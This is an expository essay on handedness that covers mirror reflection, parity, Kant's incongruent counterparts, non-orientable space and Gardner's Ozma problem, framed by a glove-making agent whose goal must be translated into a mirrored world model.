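# Left, right and the Ozma problem: can a preference about handedness survive a mirror reflection?

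## What does it mean to reflect a model of the world?

A shape is handed, or chiral, if no amount of sliding and turning will make it coincide with its mirror image. Gloves, shoes and screws are handed, but a plain teacup is not. The two gloves of a pair agree in every length and angle, yet the left one will not fit a right hand. In 1768 Immanuel Kant took this as evidence about the nature of space. Martin Gardner, who wrote about mathematics for general readers, asked how we could explain the word "left" to distant correspondents who share no object with us, a puzzle known as the Ozma problem. In 1957 physicists found that the weak force, which governs some kinds of radioactive decay, produces certain processes and their mirror images at different rates. These ideas bear on whether a preference that mentions left or right keeps a definite meaning when someone replaces its holder's picture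 of the world with the mirror image.

Suppose an agent (any person or thing that acts to achieve a goal) runs a workshop and wants to make left-handed gloves. It works from a description of the world, and its goal is defined in terms of that description. A glove counts as "left-handed" if the coordinates of its thumb, fingers and palm meet a certain condition. Overnight, someone replaces the description with a mirrored one, so gloves that used to have left-handed coordinates now have right-handed ones. One might argue that the agent should keep making the same gloves, since only the description changed, or that it should make gloves whose coordinates meet the old condition, since its goal refers to coordinates. The answer depends on what "mirrored" means here, and the word has at least three meanings that are easy to confuse.

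### Reflection, handedness and orientation

A reflection is a map that turns everything into its mirror image. It keeps all distances the same and swaps left with right. If the mirror is the plane x = 0, the point (x, y, z) goes to (−x, y, z).

Physicists usually reverse all three axes instead, sending (x, y, z) to (−x, −y, −z), and call this the parity transformation. Forman (1982), in *Parity*, explains the preference: mirror reflection is familiar but awkward to express mathematically, and reversing all three axes amounts to a mirror reflection followed by a half turn. A single point shows this. The mirror takes (2, 3, 5) to (−2, 3, 5). A half turn about the x-axis leaves x alone and reverses the other two coordinates, which gives (−2, −3, −5). If diag(a, b, c) stands for the operation that multiplies x by a, y by b and z by c, then

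diag(1, −1, −1) · diag(−1, 1, 1) = diag(−1, −1, −1).

We have no reason to think the world would behave differently upside down, so we can ignore the half turn. Forman notes that if a process and its parity-transformed version behave differently, the difference must come from the reflection. His example is a glove, which fits the other hand when turned inside out.

A reflection can never be a rotation, and Lin (2020), in *Chirality Through Classical Physics*, gives a short proof using determinants. The determinant of an operation is the factor by which it multiplies volumes, with a minus sign if it produces mirror images; for diag(a, b, c) it is a·b·c. Every rotation has determinant +1 and every reflection has −1. Determinants multiply when one operation follows another, so no sequence of rotations can produce a reflection, while two reflections always produce a rotation. Whether reversing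 every axis produces a mirror image depends on the number of dimensions. On a flat sheet, reversing both axes has determinant (−1)(−1) = +1 and only turns the sheet around, which is why Lester (2021), in *Chiral measurements*, suggests reversing just one axis for flat figures.

An object is handed, or chiral, if no rigid motion makes it coincide with its mirror image. A person standing with both arms down is not handed in this sense (ignoring the heart and other asymmetries), but becomes handed by raising one arm. Lester's definition makes explicit that handedness is relative to a list of permitted motions, which the everyday definition leaves implicit. An object lacks handedness exactly when some permitted motion carries it to its mirror image. For gloves, the permitted motions are slides and rotations, but not turning the glove inside out.

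Kant called a pair such as a left and a right glove "incongruent counterparts". *How to Be a Relationalist* (Dasgupta, 2020) describes how the gloves get their labels. We sort a heap of gloves into two classes, so that a rigid motion can make two gloves coincide if and only if they are in the same class. We then call one class "left-handed" and the other "right-handed". The sorting requires no prior grasp of left and right, though the naming picks out one class rather than the other.

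Coordinates only let us compare the handedness of one object with that of another. Suppose a glove with its thumb held out at a right angle has three unit arrows attached: t along the thumb, f along the fingers, and p straight out from the palm. Let h be the determinant of the matrix whose columns are t, f and p. In the axes of an ordinary physics textbook, h is +1 for a right glove and −1 for a left one. Turning the glove leaves h unchanged, and reflecting the glove reverses its sign. But the three axes are themselves a handed object, so h = +1 means only that the glove has the same handedness as the axes.

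Choosing an orientation means deciding which kind of handed object counts as positive and applying that choice consistently throughout a space. Saunders (2007), in *Mirroring as an A Priori Symmetry*, describes this using coordinate systems. On a suitable space they fall into two families, a left atlas and a right atlas, and the members of each family agree with one another wherever they overlap. Giulini (2026), in *The Meaning and Facets of Symmetry in Physics*, gives an example of an unsuitable space, the Möbius strip, which is a band with a half twist. A flat figure with two legs of unequal length, slid once around the strip, comes back as its mirror image, so no choice of "positive" can stay consistent all the way round. Ordinary three-dimensional Euclidean space has no such paths, so a choice made at one place extends without conflict to every other.

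### Models, goals and translations

A world model is an agent's description of the states the world can be in, how actions change the state, and what the agent observes in each one. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2018) uses a simple model with a finite list of states that the agent does not see directly. For each action, a table gives the probabilities of moving from one state to another, and a separate table gives the probability of each observation in each state.

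In the workshop, a glove and a wooden hand lie on a bench. Each can be left or right, so there are four states: LL, LR, RL and RR, with the glove written first. The agent can leave the glove alone or turn it inside out. Turning it swaps LL with RL and LR with RR. A bell rings when the glove fits the wooden hand, so the agent hears it in LL and RR and hears nothing in LR and RL.

A utility function assigns a number to each state, higher for states the agent prefers. An agent that wants a left glove and does not care about the wooden hand has U(LL) = U(LR) = 1 and U(RL) = U(RR) = 0.

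If the agent moves to a new model, U has no values for the new states. A translation of the goal supplies them through a map φ from new states to old ones: the worth of a new state s is U(φ(s)). Suppose that the new model also records whether the glove is red or blue. The obvious φ drops the colour, and a red left glove gets the value that a left glove had before. (De Blanc looks for φ by comparing the structure of the two models, a method with its own consequences for mirrored ones.)

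An ontological crisis occurs when an agent's goal is stated in terms that its new model lacks or no longer fixes. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) lists this difficulty among the open problems for agents that are part of the world they model. De Blanc gives the example of an agent that must keep a region at a certain temperature, defined through the motion of atoms, and then adopts a quantum model in which atoms are not basic objects. The glove-maker's case is less drastic because the mirrored model still contains gloves of both kinds, though there may no longer be a fact about which kind the goal referred to.

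A model has mirror symmetry if reflecting every state leaves all of its laws and predictions unchanged. In the workshop, reflection exchanges LL with RR and LR with RL. Starting from LL, turning the glove and then reflecting everything gives RL and then LR, while reflecting first and then turning the glove gives RR and then LR. Both orders end in the same state, and this holds from the other starting states too. The bell also rings in both LL and RR. So the model has mirror symmetry, even though the utility function does not, since U(LL) = 1 and U(RR) = 0.

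It matters that the reflection covers the wooden hand as well as the glove. If only the glove is reflected, LL becomes RL and the bell stops ringing. Saunders calls this kind of test a Cinderella experiment, after the shoe. The result depends on whether two handed things match, and reflecting everything preserves the match. Lin makes the same point with knots. A square knot consists of a twist of one hand followed by a twist of the other, and its complete mirror image holds just as well. Reversing only one of the twists produces a granny knot, which comes undone much more easily.

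Real laws can have the symmetry too. If we replace every position by its negative in Newton's theory of gravitation, all accelerations change sign. So do all the forces, because each force points along the difference between two positions, and its strength depends only on the distance between them, which has not changed. The equation still balances, so the mirror image of any possible motion of the planets is also a possible motion.

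Feynman (1957) explains why magnetism works the same way in a mirror, even though textbooks use a right-hand rule to find the north pole of a coil. Alice, behind the looking glass, would call the north pole a south pole. But to work out which way a magnet pushes a wire, she would have to use her hand rule a second time, and she would get the correct motion. The two reversals cancel, so only the name of the pole changes.

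### Three readings of "a reflected model"

X stands for the contents of the world and their history, and B for the fixed background that the laws rely on and the contents do not alter. Giulini writes a law as E(X, B) = 0, an equation that holds for possible histories and no others. P stands for the reflection.

On the mildest reading, a reflected model describes the same world with the axes reversed. A left glove that had h = −1 now has h = +1, and a law that used a right-hand rule now needs a left-hand rule. Giulini calls this sort of change, where several mathematical descriptions stand for one physical state, a gauge transformation. An agent that knows only the axes have changed should use the φ that undoes the reversal, and so sew the same gloves as before. If it kept aiming for h = −1, it would be misreading the new coordinates and would make right gloves instead.

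A contents-only reflection changes the world itself. Gloves, wooden hands, customers and stars all become their mirror images while the laws stay the same, so (X, B) becomes (PX, B). Whether the result is a possible world depends on what the laws actually are. Feynman states the principle that physicists once took for granted in a form an engineer could test on a small scale: if you build a second apparatus that is the mirror image of the first in every part, it will behave in the mirrored way.

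In a full reflection, the laws change along with the contents, and (X, B) becomes (PX, PB). The result is always consistent, provided that the mathematics includes everything the laws rely on, so we learn nothing about nature from it. Giulini calls such invariance mere covariance and reserves "symmetry" for the stricter case where B stays fixed. Saunders similarly distinguishes trivial mirror symmetry, which he argues holds for any physical theory set in a space of the usual mathematical kind, from special mirror symmetry, which a theory may lack.

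We can distinguish the readings with an invented law under which left gloves shrink in the wash and right gloves keep their size. The example starts with a left glove.

| Reading | Glove on the bench | Law | After the wash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redescription | The same left glove, now with h = +1 | The same law, now in the form "gloves with h = +1 shrink" | It shrinks |
| Contents-only reflection | A right glove | Left gloves shrink | It keeps its size |
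| Full reflection | A right glove | Right gloves shrink | It shrinks |

The background B of this law must include something that distinguishes left gloves from right ones. According to *Reflections on Parity Nonconservation* (2022), real laws that lack mirror symmetry require space itself to have an orientation, though some philosophers resist this conclusion.

With gravity in place of the washing law, the difference between the last two rows disappears, for a general reason. Let F be the rule that takes the state of the world now to its state a moment later. After a full reflection the rule is PFP, which undoes the reflection, applies the old rule and reflects again. Applied to the reflected state Ps, it gives PFs, because two reflections cancel. This is the mirror image of what would have happened without the reflection. After a contents-only reflection, the old rule F acts on Ps and gives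 FPs. The two outcomes agree for every state exactly when PF = FP, meaning that it makes no difference whether we reflect the state before or after letting time pass. Lin gives this as the meaning of a symmetry of the laws. The workshop model passed the same test with LL, and the washing law fails it. In quantum mechanics, the Hamiltonian, the operator that generates change over time, takes the place of F, and Saunders's version of the condition is that P commutes with it.

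A full reflection and a redescription are harder to separate, because they produce the same formulas. Both replace X by PX and B by PB, and they differ only in whether the world itself changed. Giulini holds that an operation counts as a real change only if something shows the difference, such as a surrounding laboratory that stayed as it was. If the whole universe is reflected, nothing is left to show the difference. Saunders goes further and holds that the world and its complete mirror image are one state of affairs under two descriptions. Anyone who believes that all left hands share a property beyond matching one another will disagree.

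When the laws have mirror symmetry, PB is the same as B, and reflecting only the contents also produces those formulas. An agent that finds itself with a mirrored model of such a world therefore cannot tell from the model alone which of the three things happened. If somebody only reversed the axes, the agent should sew the same kind of glove as yesterday. If every glove, pattern and customer changed hands overnight, along with the agent, we cannot use yesterday's gloves to decide what it should sew until we know what made them left-handed.

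## What makes a hand left rather than right?

Kant thought that a hand could be left even if nothing else existed to compare it with. If he was right, yesterday's gloves had a property of their own that an overnight reflection could take away, and the glove-maker's goal may have been about that property. If he was wrong, calling a glove "left" only meant that it matched certain other things, and reflecting everything leaves those matches in place.

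### Kant's argument of 1768

Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz held that space is only a set of relations between bodies, such as their distances from one another. Isaac Newton held that space exists in its own right, like a container that would remain if it were emptied. Kant took Newton's side in *On the First Ground of the Distinction of Regions in Space* (1768). According to Huggett (2024), in *Through the Looking Glass and What Immanuel Found There*, Kant was unimpressed by the earlier arguments for Newton's view, except Leonhard Euler's argument that followers of Leibniz cannot state the laws of motion properly. But Kant considered that a proof for engineers, and he wanted one that would convince geometers.

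Kant started from incongruent counterparts, such as a pair of hands, and asked readers to imagine that the first thing ever created was a single human hand. He thought it would have to be either a right or a left hand, even though there would be no glove, body or second hand for it to match.

Romeyn (2005), in *Enantiomorphy and Time*, reconstructs the argument from five premises. (He admits that this is a simplified, modern version.) In plain words they are:

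1. A handed object is definitely of one kind or the other.
2. Which kind it is, if any, is a geometric fact about it.
3. Relations among objects and their parts settle all the geometric facts about an object, and whatever they leave open has no answer. (This is Leibniz's view.)
4. Those relations do not themselves mention left or right.
5. Relations that do not mention left or right cannot settle which of the two an object is.

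If the lone hand is left, that is a geometric fact, so on Leibniz's view some relation must determine it. But the only relations available are distances and the like, which don't distinguish left from right. The hand is therefore neither left nor right, which contradicts the first premise. At least one of the five premises must be false, and Kant rejected Leibniz's.

He proposed instead that a hand is left or right because of its relation to absolute space as a whole. He conceded that nobody can perceive this relation directly, and that we become aware of it only by comparing one body with another. Scholars disagree about what he meant by absolute space. Rukgaber (2016), in *The Asymmetry of Space*, takes it to be something dynamic, built on forces, rather than an inert container.

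### What six lengths leave open

The last premise is mathematical, and we can check it on a tetrahedron, a solid with four triangular faces. A tetrahedron can stand in for a hand because, as Huggett notes, any handed object in n dimensions contains n + 1 points that by themselves cannot coincide with the corresponding points of its mirror image. For a hand, four well-chosen points are enough, and they form the corners of a tetrahedron.

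Let a tetrahedron have corners O = (0,0,0), A = (1,0,0), B = (0,2,0) and C = (0,0,3). The edges from O have lengths 1, 2 and 3, and the other three are AB = √5, AC = √10 and BC = √13. The signed volume V is one sixth of the determinant of the matrix whose columns are the positions of A, B and C. Here the determinant is 6, so V = 1. Reflecting the tetrahedron in the plane x = 0 moves A to (−1,0,0) and leaves the other corners where they were. All six edges keep their lengths, but V becomes −1.

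One might hope that a cleverer calculation would recover the sign from the lengths. The most we can get from them is the dot products of the columns, for example

a·b = (|a|² + |b|² − |a − b|²)/2 = (1 + 4 − 5)/2 = 0.

The same formula gives (1 + 9 − 10)/2 = 0 for a·c and (4 + 9 − 13)/2 = 0 for b·c. These products are the entries of MᵀM, which is therefore diag(1, 4, 9), with determinant 36. Since det(MᵀM) = (det M)², det M is either 6 or −6. The lengths therefore fix V² = 1 but not the sign of V. Any formula that uses only the lengths must give the same answer for both solids, because they have the same six lengths.

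We cannot move one solid onto the other either. All six edges differ in length, so we can recognise each corner by the edges that meet there. A motion that carried the solid onto its image would therefore have to take every corner to its own reflection. The reflection is the only distance-preserving map of space that does this, and no sequence of slides and rotations can produce a reflection.

The solid's handedness depends on its unequal edges. If we move B to (0,1,0), the plane x = y divides the solid into mirror-image halves and the handedness disappears. Huggett defines a handed object as one with no plane of symmetry. This works for hands but needs a small correction, because a skewed brick whose faces are all slanted parallelograms may have no such plane and still not be handed. Reversing all three axes through its centre (a reflection plus a half turn) leaves the brick unchanged, so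 a half turn is enough to make its mirror image match it.

Kant later drew a different conclusion from the same geometry. In his inaugural dissertation of 1770, he used incongruent counterparts to argue that our knowledge of space rests on intuition, meaning direct acquaintance with particular things, and that concepts alone cannot supply it. With the tetrahedron, for instance, someone who has only the list of lengths could build either solid, and we would have to show them an example to say which one we meant.

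By 1783 Kant had changed the target of his argument again. In the *Prolegomena to Any Future Metaphysics*, he begins his discussion of mirror images by observing that a hand or an ear closely resembles its reflection, yet the reflection could never take its place. He found this paradoxical, and his solution was that space is the form in which we perceive things and does not belong to things as they are in themselves. Romeyn points out that this answers two separate questions, how we tell left from right and what makes a hand left. Kant could merge them because he held that our way of framing spatial objects is part of what makes them the objects they are. Anyone who doesn't share that view still has to explain what makes a hand left.

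### The fitting account

Huggett accepts Kant's geometry but denies that it undermines Leibniz's view, at least if space is Euclidean. He imagines a world that contains only hands of the same shape and size. The hands fall into two classes, as Dasgupta's gloves did, and which class we call "left" is purely a convention. Huggett calls this the fitting account, because handedness depends on how a thing fits other handed things.

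A follower of Leibniz has to explain what "motion" means here without assuming a space for things to move through. For Huggett, a relative motion is a series of arrangements of bodies, each with its own distances. The motion is geometrically possible if every arrangement would fit into three-dimensional Euclidean space, treated purely as mathematics. Two bodies match if some continuous, geometrically possible motion keeps the distances inside each body constant and ends with the bodies coinciding. Physical obstacles do not matter, so two solid globes of equal size match even though neither could pass into the other.

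The account also has to cover comparisons between different kinds of object, such as hands and gloves, or hands and screws. A glove has the same handedness as a hand if the hand fits inside it without badly stretching it. The rule for screws is less obvious. A screw has the same handedness as a hand if turning it the way the hand's curled fingers point makes it advance in the direction of the thumb. Nothing forced us to choose this rule over its opposite. Huggett also considers irregular rocks that come in two mirror-image forms. We could pair one form with right hands by some rule, but the mirror image of that rule would pair the other form with right hands, and neither rule is more correct.

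The determinant h, which gave a glove +1 or −1, does not avoid this problem, because its sign depends on the order in which we list the arrows. We listed the glove's arrows in the order thumb, fingers, palm, and exchanging any two columns would have reversed the sign. To apply h to rocks, we would first have to decide which bump counts as the thumb. Huggett concludes that there is no general notion of "same handedness" that already covers new kinds of object, and that we extend the notion each time we meet one.

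### Back to the lone hand

On the fitting account, the lone hand has the same handedness as itself, and there is nothing with the opposite handedness. So the hand is neither left nor right, and the first premise of Kant's argument is false. Romeyn recounts that Peter Remnant made a similar argument in 1963.

Kant thought this absurd. If the hand were neither left nor right, he argued, it would fit equally well on either side of a human body, which is impossible. To test this argument, Huggett adds to the hand's universe a body whose two halves are perfect mirror images. Wherever the body appears, the lone hand matches exactly one of the body's hands. The three hands now fall into two definite classes, one containing the lone hand and its match, and the other containing the body's other hand.

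Kant would still ask whether the hand matches the body's left hand or its right. Huggett replies that this begs the question, because it assumes that one of the body's hands is the left one by virtue of some fact beyond which hands match which. A follower of Leibniz denies that there is any such fact. Without that assumption, there is only one possible outcome, in which the hand matches one of the body's hands and not the other.

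Huggett then adds a duplicate of his own body, with a wedding ring on one hand and a graze on the other. The lone hand may match either the ringed hand or the grazed one, and nothing about it beforehand determines which. The story also leaves open how far from the hand the body will appear, but nobody concludes from this that the hand had a hidden property of "far-apartness". Likewise, the two possible matches show that the hand was left (or right) all along only if sharing a handedness depends entirely on properties that each thing has on its own. Someone who treats distance as a basic relation between bodies has no reason to accept that about matching.

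Adding absolute space does not obviously help Kant. The distances from a hand to the points of space around it don't distinguish left from right any better than the distances within the hand do. Even if space had a built-in orientation that a lone hand either matched or didn't, the ringed body could also arrive in two ways, with its ringed hand matching the orientation or not. To leave only one possible outcome, we would have to add that a left hand matches the orientation in every possible world, and Huggett sees no reason to believe that.

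Romeyn concludes that relationalists and believers in absolute space face the same choice. They must either accept that a lone hand is neither left nor right, or add something to their picture that makes it one or the other. A relationalist could treat "to the left of" as a basic relation alongside distance. A believer in absolute space could say that each point has its own identity, so that a hand filling one set of points differs from a hand filling another, even if all the distances are the same. Either way, they assume handedness, or something that can serve the same purpose, from the start.

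John Earman raised a different worry. The room he is sitting in differs from its mirror image, and he finds it incredible that this difference would vanish if everything in the room except one hand did. Romeyn doubts that this troubles a strict relationalist, who never thought the full room contained an extra fact about which of its hands were left. For the relationalist, removing the other objects only removes things to compare the hand with.

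The fitting account has the odd consequence that hands in different possible worlds cannot be compared. There is no distance between a hand in this world and a hand in another, and no motion could bring them together. Huggett therefore accepts that no hand in any other world has either the same handedness as his right hand or the opposite one. Suppose that every glove, wooden hand and customer in the glove-maker's world is reflected overnight. If we treat the worlds before and after the reflection as separate, the fitting account allows no fact about whether today's gloves have the same handedness as yesterday's. If the reflection happens within one continuing world, the answer depends on whether the account lets us compare objects across time. Following a glove from moment to moment gives a comparison only as long as the glove moves rigidly, and an instantaneous reflection interrupts that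 rigid motion.

### The shape of the whole of space

Graham Nerlich thought that "What makes a hand handed at all?" was a more promising question for Kant's side than "What makes it left rather than right?" A lone hand may be neither left nor right, but surely it differs from a teacup in being handed. Nerlich's answer, as Romeyn presents it, is that a hand is handed because of the space it is in, particularly how many dimensions that space has and how its parts join together.

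The letter F shows the effect of an extra dimension. On a sheet of paper we cannot slide or turn an F onto its mirror image, but we can cut it out, lift it off the sheet and flip it over. The tetrahedron could do the same if space had a fourth dimension. Give every corner a fourth coordinate of 0, then rotate the solid in the plane of the first and fourth axes. O, B and C stay put, while A moves to

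(cos θ, 0, 0, sin θ).

Its distance from O remains 1, because cos²θ + sin²θ = 1, and its distances from B and C remain √5 and √10 for the same reason, so no edge changes length during the rotation. At θ = 180° it reaches (−1, 0, 0, 0), which completes the mirror image.

We can get the same result in three dimensions if space has a twist like the Möbius strip's. One example is a corridor 100 metres long in which anyone who leaves through the far end at (100, y, z) comes in at the near end at (0, −y, z). If we slide the tetrahedron along the corridor until it returns, B moves from (0,2,0) to (0,−2,0) and V changes from 1 to −1. An inhabitant would notice nothing unusual at the join, because every short stretch of the corridor is ordinary Euclidean space. Mathematicians call both this space and the Möbius strip non-orientable.

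Left and right still exist in such a space, but only locally. The lecture slides *Kant and Handedness* suggest calling two things incongruent counterparts if no rigid motion *within the closely surrounding region* makes them coincide. By that definition, a workshop in the corridor still has two kinds of glove, and only one kind fits each wooden hand. But if the glove-maker opens a branch halfway along, a glove sent the short way through the middle will fit one of the branch's wooden hands, while an identical glove sent the other way, across the join, will fit the opposite one, so the two workshops can agree on a meaning of "left" only if they also agree on a delivery route.

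Nerlich challenges the relationalist to say how the two kinds of space differ when there are only a few bodies and no space containing them. The tetrahedron's six edges have the same lengths in the corridor as in ordinary space, so we cannot tell from those lengths whether it is handed. A believer in absolute space can appeal to the shape of space itself. Huggett's relationalist has to say that some abstract space governs which motions are possible, and that this space is either orientable or not. Huggett concedes that an opponent might feel cheated until someone explains what entitles the relationalist to one abstract space over another. He also thinks nobody has yet given Nerlich a completely satisfactory answer.

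Oliver Pooley tried to avoid the problem by defining handedness through every abstract space of the right dimension that a body would fit into. The body counts as handed if no rigid motion in any of these spaces has the same result as a reflection. This works only if the relations between a body's parts let it fit into only orientable spaces or only non-orientable ones. *Mirror symmetry* (2003) objects that a body might fit into both, and would then fail to be handed because of a space unrelated to the one it is in. A tetrahedron specified only by its edge lengths, for example, fits into both ordinary space and the corridor. Pooley could perhaps appeal to further relations, such as a second distance between two corners measured the long way round, but those lengths already seem to describe the corridor more than the solid.

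### Is handedness a shape?

A left glove seems to be left because of its shape, and its shape seems to belong to the glove alone. Parsons (2007) defends this view in *The shapes of incongruent counterparts*, where he holds that being left-hand-shaped is intrinsic, meaning that it does not depend on anything outside the hand. He disagrees with Kant and Nerlich, who think it depends on space, and with Gardner, who thinks it depends on other objects.

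Non-orientable space is a serious problem for him. He compares two possible worlds that differ only far away from us, where one of them has a twist. In the twisted world, a left hand can travel round and come back to coincide with a right hand. Moving a thing rigidly does not change its shape, so the two hands must have the same shape. But a left hand seems to have the same shape in both worlds, since the twist is far away, and so does a right hand. So left and right hands have the same shape in the untwisted world too, and handedness is not a matter of shape.

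Parsons avoids the problem by saying that a hand in the twisted world does not have the same shape as its lookalike in the untwisted one. On this view, there are three hand shapes: left, right, and a non-orientable shape that is its own mirror image. Every hand in the twisted world has this third shape, even if it looks left.

Parsons offers two answers to whether a left hand and a non-orientable hand could exist together, and is unsure which he prefers. The answer he calls conservative rules the combination out, much as a two-dimensional space rules out solid objects. He admits that this is in tension with his main thesis, because the shape of one thing would limit the shapes other things can have. The liberal answer allows the combination. Two gloves might then both fit only a left hand today, yet after the same long journey one would fit a right hand while the other still fitted a left.

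The liberal answer faces a problem if the gloves travel together. Suppose we tie them side by side so that the distances between them stay constant. At the start, a short slide moves one glove onto the other, and since their arrangement doesn't change, the same slide must work when they return. They should then fit the same hand. To keep the liberal answer, Parsons would have to say that the pair cannot make a journey that each glove could make alone, which is hard to believe if the two look alike throughout the journey.

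Parsons himself worries more about action at a distance. He imagines tiny flat people who live on part of a two-kilometre loop of paper, nearly a kilometre from where he stands. If he cuts the loop at his end, puts in a half twist and rejoins it, from that moment their left gloves can become right gloves by travelling around the loop. It would be absurd to say that he changed the gloves' shape from so far away. He replies that the people could always have flipped a glove through the third dimension, so their gloves never had an orientable shape. This reply fails if God puts the twist into space itself, with no extra dimension to flip things through. Parsons says that God would then have to change the shape of every handed thing at the same moment, which would be "just a widespread miracle" and not an influence travelling from one place to another.

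That is consistent, but it makes the supposed shapes very hard to detect. A glove-maker who measured every glove before and after the miracle would get the same numbers. The only difference would be in what happens to a glove that travels round the twist, and it seems simpler to count that as a fact about the journey. Nerlich's view handles the case more naturally, since it lets the gloves stay as they are while the space around them changes. A law of nature that treats the two hands differently might support the intrinsic view better, and Earman used such laws to challenge the relationalist.

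### Could we find out whether space is orientable?

The obvious test is to send a glove on a long trip and see which hand it fits when it returns. The physicist Mark Hadley discussed experiments of this kind in 2002, and Bielińska and Read, in *Testing Spacetime Orientability*, examine what they could establish. They define the property in nearly the same terms. Space is orientable if we can carry a set of three perpendicular arrows round any closed path and bring it back with the handedness it had at the start. (They distinguish this from the orientability of time and of spacetime as a whole, which can come apart from it.)

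A glove that came back reversed would be striking but hard to interpret. We would need to know that other handed things also come back reversed, because otherwise the trip might have affected only gloves. We would also need some reason to connect the behaviour of objects with the structure of space. Space might guide how objects behave, or facts about space might merely summarise that behaviour. Bielińska and Read think that either view would justify inferring the structure of space from the behaviour of objects.

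We also could not point to the place where the reversal happened. Hadley wrote of a region that is not orientable, but orientability is a global property. Two spaces can be identical in every small neighbourhood and still differ in orientability, as the corridor and ordinary space do. Some closed paths on a Möbius strip reverse a figure and others do not, even when they pass through the same area.

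Negative results are even weaker. The definition covers every closed path, so if a thousand gloves returned unchanged, that would show only that the paths they took don't reverse a glove, and a longer path still might.

Other tests do not require anyone to make the trip. If the laws of nature treat left and right differently, as the weak force appears to, one can argue that those laws require space to have an orientation, and so to be orientable. That assumes the same laws hold everywhere, which no local experiment can guarantee. Another argument uses the existence of electrons and similar particles. The standard equations for them in curved spacetime use a set of axes at every point that varies smoothly from place to place, which is possible only if spacetime is orientable. Bielińska and Read point out that Ogievetsky and Polubarinov found a way in 1965 to write the equations without those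 axes, so this argument is not conclusive.

They are more hopeful about two recent proposals. Even in empty space the electric field fluctuates slightly, and the pattern of these fluctuations depends on the overall shape of space. A charged particle would therefore jiggle differently in a non-orientable space, and we could in principle detect this in a laboratory. So far physicists have seen no sign of it at everyday or astronomical scales, but the effect might only show up at scales too large or too small to measure.

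The other proposal uses the microwave background, the faint radiation left over from the early universe. If space joins up with itself, we might see the same parts of the early universe in different directions, which would produce pairs of circles in the sky with matching temperature patterns. Searches have found none, which rules out some possible shapes for the universe, but a nearly flat universe could still have circles outside the range the searches covered. Bielińska and Read conclude that we can test orientability in principle, though perhaps not in practice.

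## Can "left" be explained to someone who shares no object with us?

In ordinary space, where no journey can reverse a glove, two distant workshops can agree on what "left" means by sending a glove from one to the other. Now suppose the second workshop is near another star, and a glove-maker in the first can reach it only by radio. The people there make gloves of both kinds and know all of our language except the words "left" and "right". The glove-maker wants to order a left glove and has to decide how to describe it.

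### The Ozma problem

Martin Gardner named the Ozma problem in his book *The Ambidextrous Universe* (1964). According to *The Ozma Problem and the Fall of Parity* (Gardner, 1991), astronomers had once thought planets were extremely rare, but had come to suspect that they were common and that some of their inhabitants might be trying to contact others. Gardner asked whether we could explain "left" to such beings once both sides could talk. We may send a message of any length and ask for any experiment, but the signals must consist only of pulses, like Morse code, and there must be no handed object that both sides can observe.

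Without the second restriction, the problem would be easy. Scientific American's *Galactic Challenge Part III* collects readers' solutions, one of which uses four galaxies that do not lie in a single plane. We put the origin at our own galaxy and name the lines to the other three x, y and z. If the listeners can see the same galaxies, they can set up the same axes.

L. Marlon, who reviewed the book for *Physics Today* in 1965, traced the name to Project Ozma. In the spring of 1960 the astronomer Frank Drake used a radio telescope in West Virginia to listen for signals from two nearby stars, Tau Ceti and Epsilon Eridani. He named the project after the princess who rules the Land of Oz in L. Frank Baum's children's books.

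Charles Howard Hinton, who wrote about the fourth dimension, had already stated the puzzle in 1888. Two years later the psychologist William James gave a version using a cube with four faces labelled "top", "bottom", "front" and "back". James thought that no form of words could tell another person which of the two remaining faces was the right and which the left. In February 1957 Feynman used almost the same set-up as Gardner, asking how to tell a being on another planet which side of the body our hearts are on.

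### What words alone can teach

Jonathan Bennett turned the puzzle into a thesis about meaning in *The Difference Between Right and Left* (1970). He thought Kant was the first to notice something peculiar about the difference but had failed to say exactly what it was. The thesis Bennett found in Kant's writings, which he called the Kantian Hypothesis, is roughly that nobody can learn from words alone which side is "left" and which is "right", so at some point a teacher has to show an example.

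A pupil can still learn from words alone that left and right are opposites, that a left glove fits a left hand, and that whatever is on your left will be on your right after you turn around. These statements all remain true if we swap the two words, so a pupil who has the words the wrong way round will agree with every one of them, and the lesson can't expose the mistake. "Most people write with their right hand" does become false when we swap the words, but the pupil would have to look at some people to find that out.

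Most pairs of opposites are easier to teach. Someone who confused "hot" with "cold" would expect ice to melt as it got colder, and could discover the mistake with any piece of ice. Quantities can be explained too. *Pair and Impar, Even and Odd Form Fields and Electromagnetism* (2008) retells Feynman's explanation of how we could describe ourselves to aliens. We can give our height as a number of wavelengths of a particular kind of light, and our lifespan as a number of ticks of a clock that runs on that light's frequency.

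Bennett suggested that some experiments on radioactive decay refute the Kantian Hypothesis, because we could describe them in words and leave the listener to carry them out. Curd (1991), in *Showing and Telling*, argues that the hypothesis survives if we understand it properly. Much depends on what counts as "words alone". A listener who follows Bennett's message still has to observe some decaying atoms, and one could say that these atoms serve as the example the speaker would otherwise have had to show.

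### Attempts that fail

The glove-maker might try sending a picture of a left glove. In 1974 astronomers used the Arecibo telescope in Puerto Rico to send a picture as 1,679 binary digits. Since 1,679 is 23 × 73 and both factors are prime, the digits fill a rectangle in only two ways, apart from a single line. A listener can find the right one by trying both, because 23 rows of 73 give a jumble, while 73 rows of 23 give recognisable figures, including a human. But the figures are equally recognisable whether each row runs from left to right or from right to left.

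A smaller message shows how this happens. Suppose the digits 100100100100111 are arranged in five rows of three, from top to bottom. If each row starts at the left, the 1s form an L. If each row starts at the right, they form its mirror image. Starting from the bottom row as well as from the right gives the L again, turned upside down. To choose between the L and its mirror image, the listener would need to know which way our rows run. *P-Violation Manifested at the Molecular Level* points out that we could describe English writing to aliens without being able to tell them which way it runs. Adding a square border doesn't help, because it looks the same in a mirror. Each page of the primer in the Cosmic Call, a radio message of 1999 and 2003, has such a border and measures 127 by 127 pixels, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Annotated Cosmic Call Primer*.

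Three-dimensional plans have the same problem. In Scientific American's *A Galactic Challenge*, aliens send us the coordinates of every part of a spacecraft that will disintegrate unless it flies with a right-handed twist. We could plot all the coordinates and still build the mirror image, because we wouldn't know whether the aliens use right-handed axes.

*How physics got its right hand* (McMaken, 2025) traces our convention of right-handed axes to a vote of the London Mathematical Society in 1871. The physicist James Clerk Maxwell had been using left-handed axes, but found that his colleagues disagreed about the convention. He asked Peter Tait in a postcard, "Which is my right hand?", and then took the question to the society. One argument for right-handed axes was that they suit the rotation of the Earth and the orbits of the planets, if we count north as positive. Another was that mathematicians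 already drew their axes that way on the blackboard. Neither argument would help listeners who had never seen our solar system or our blackboards.

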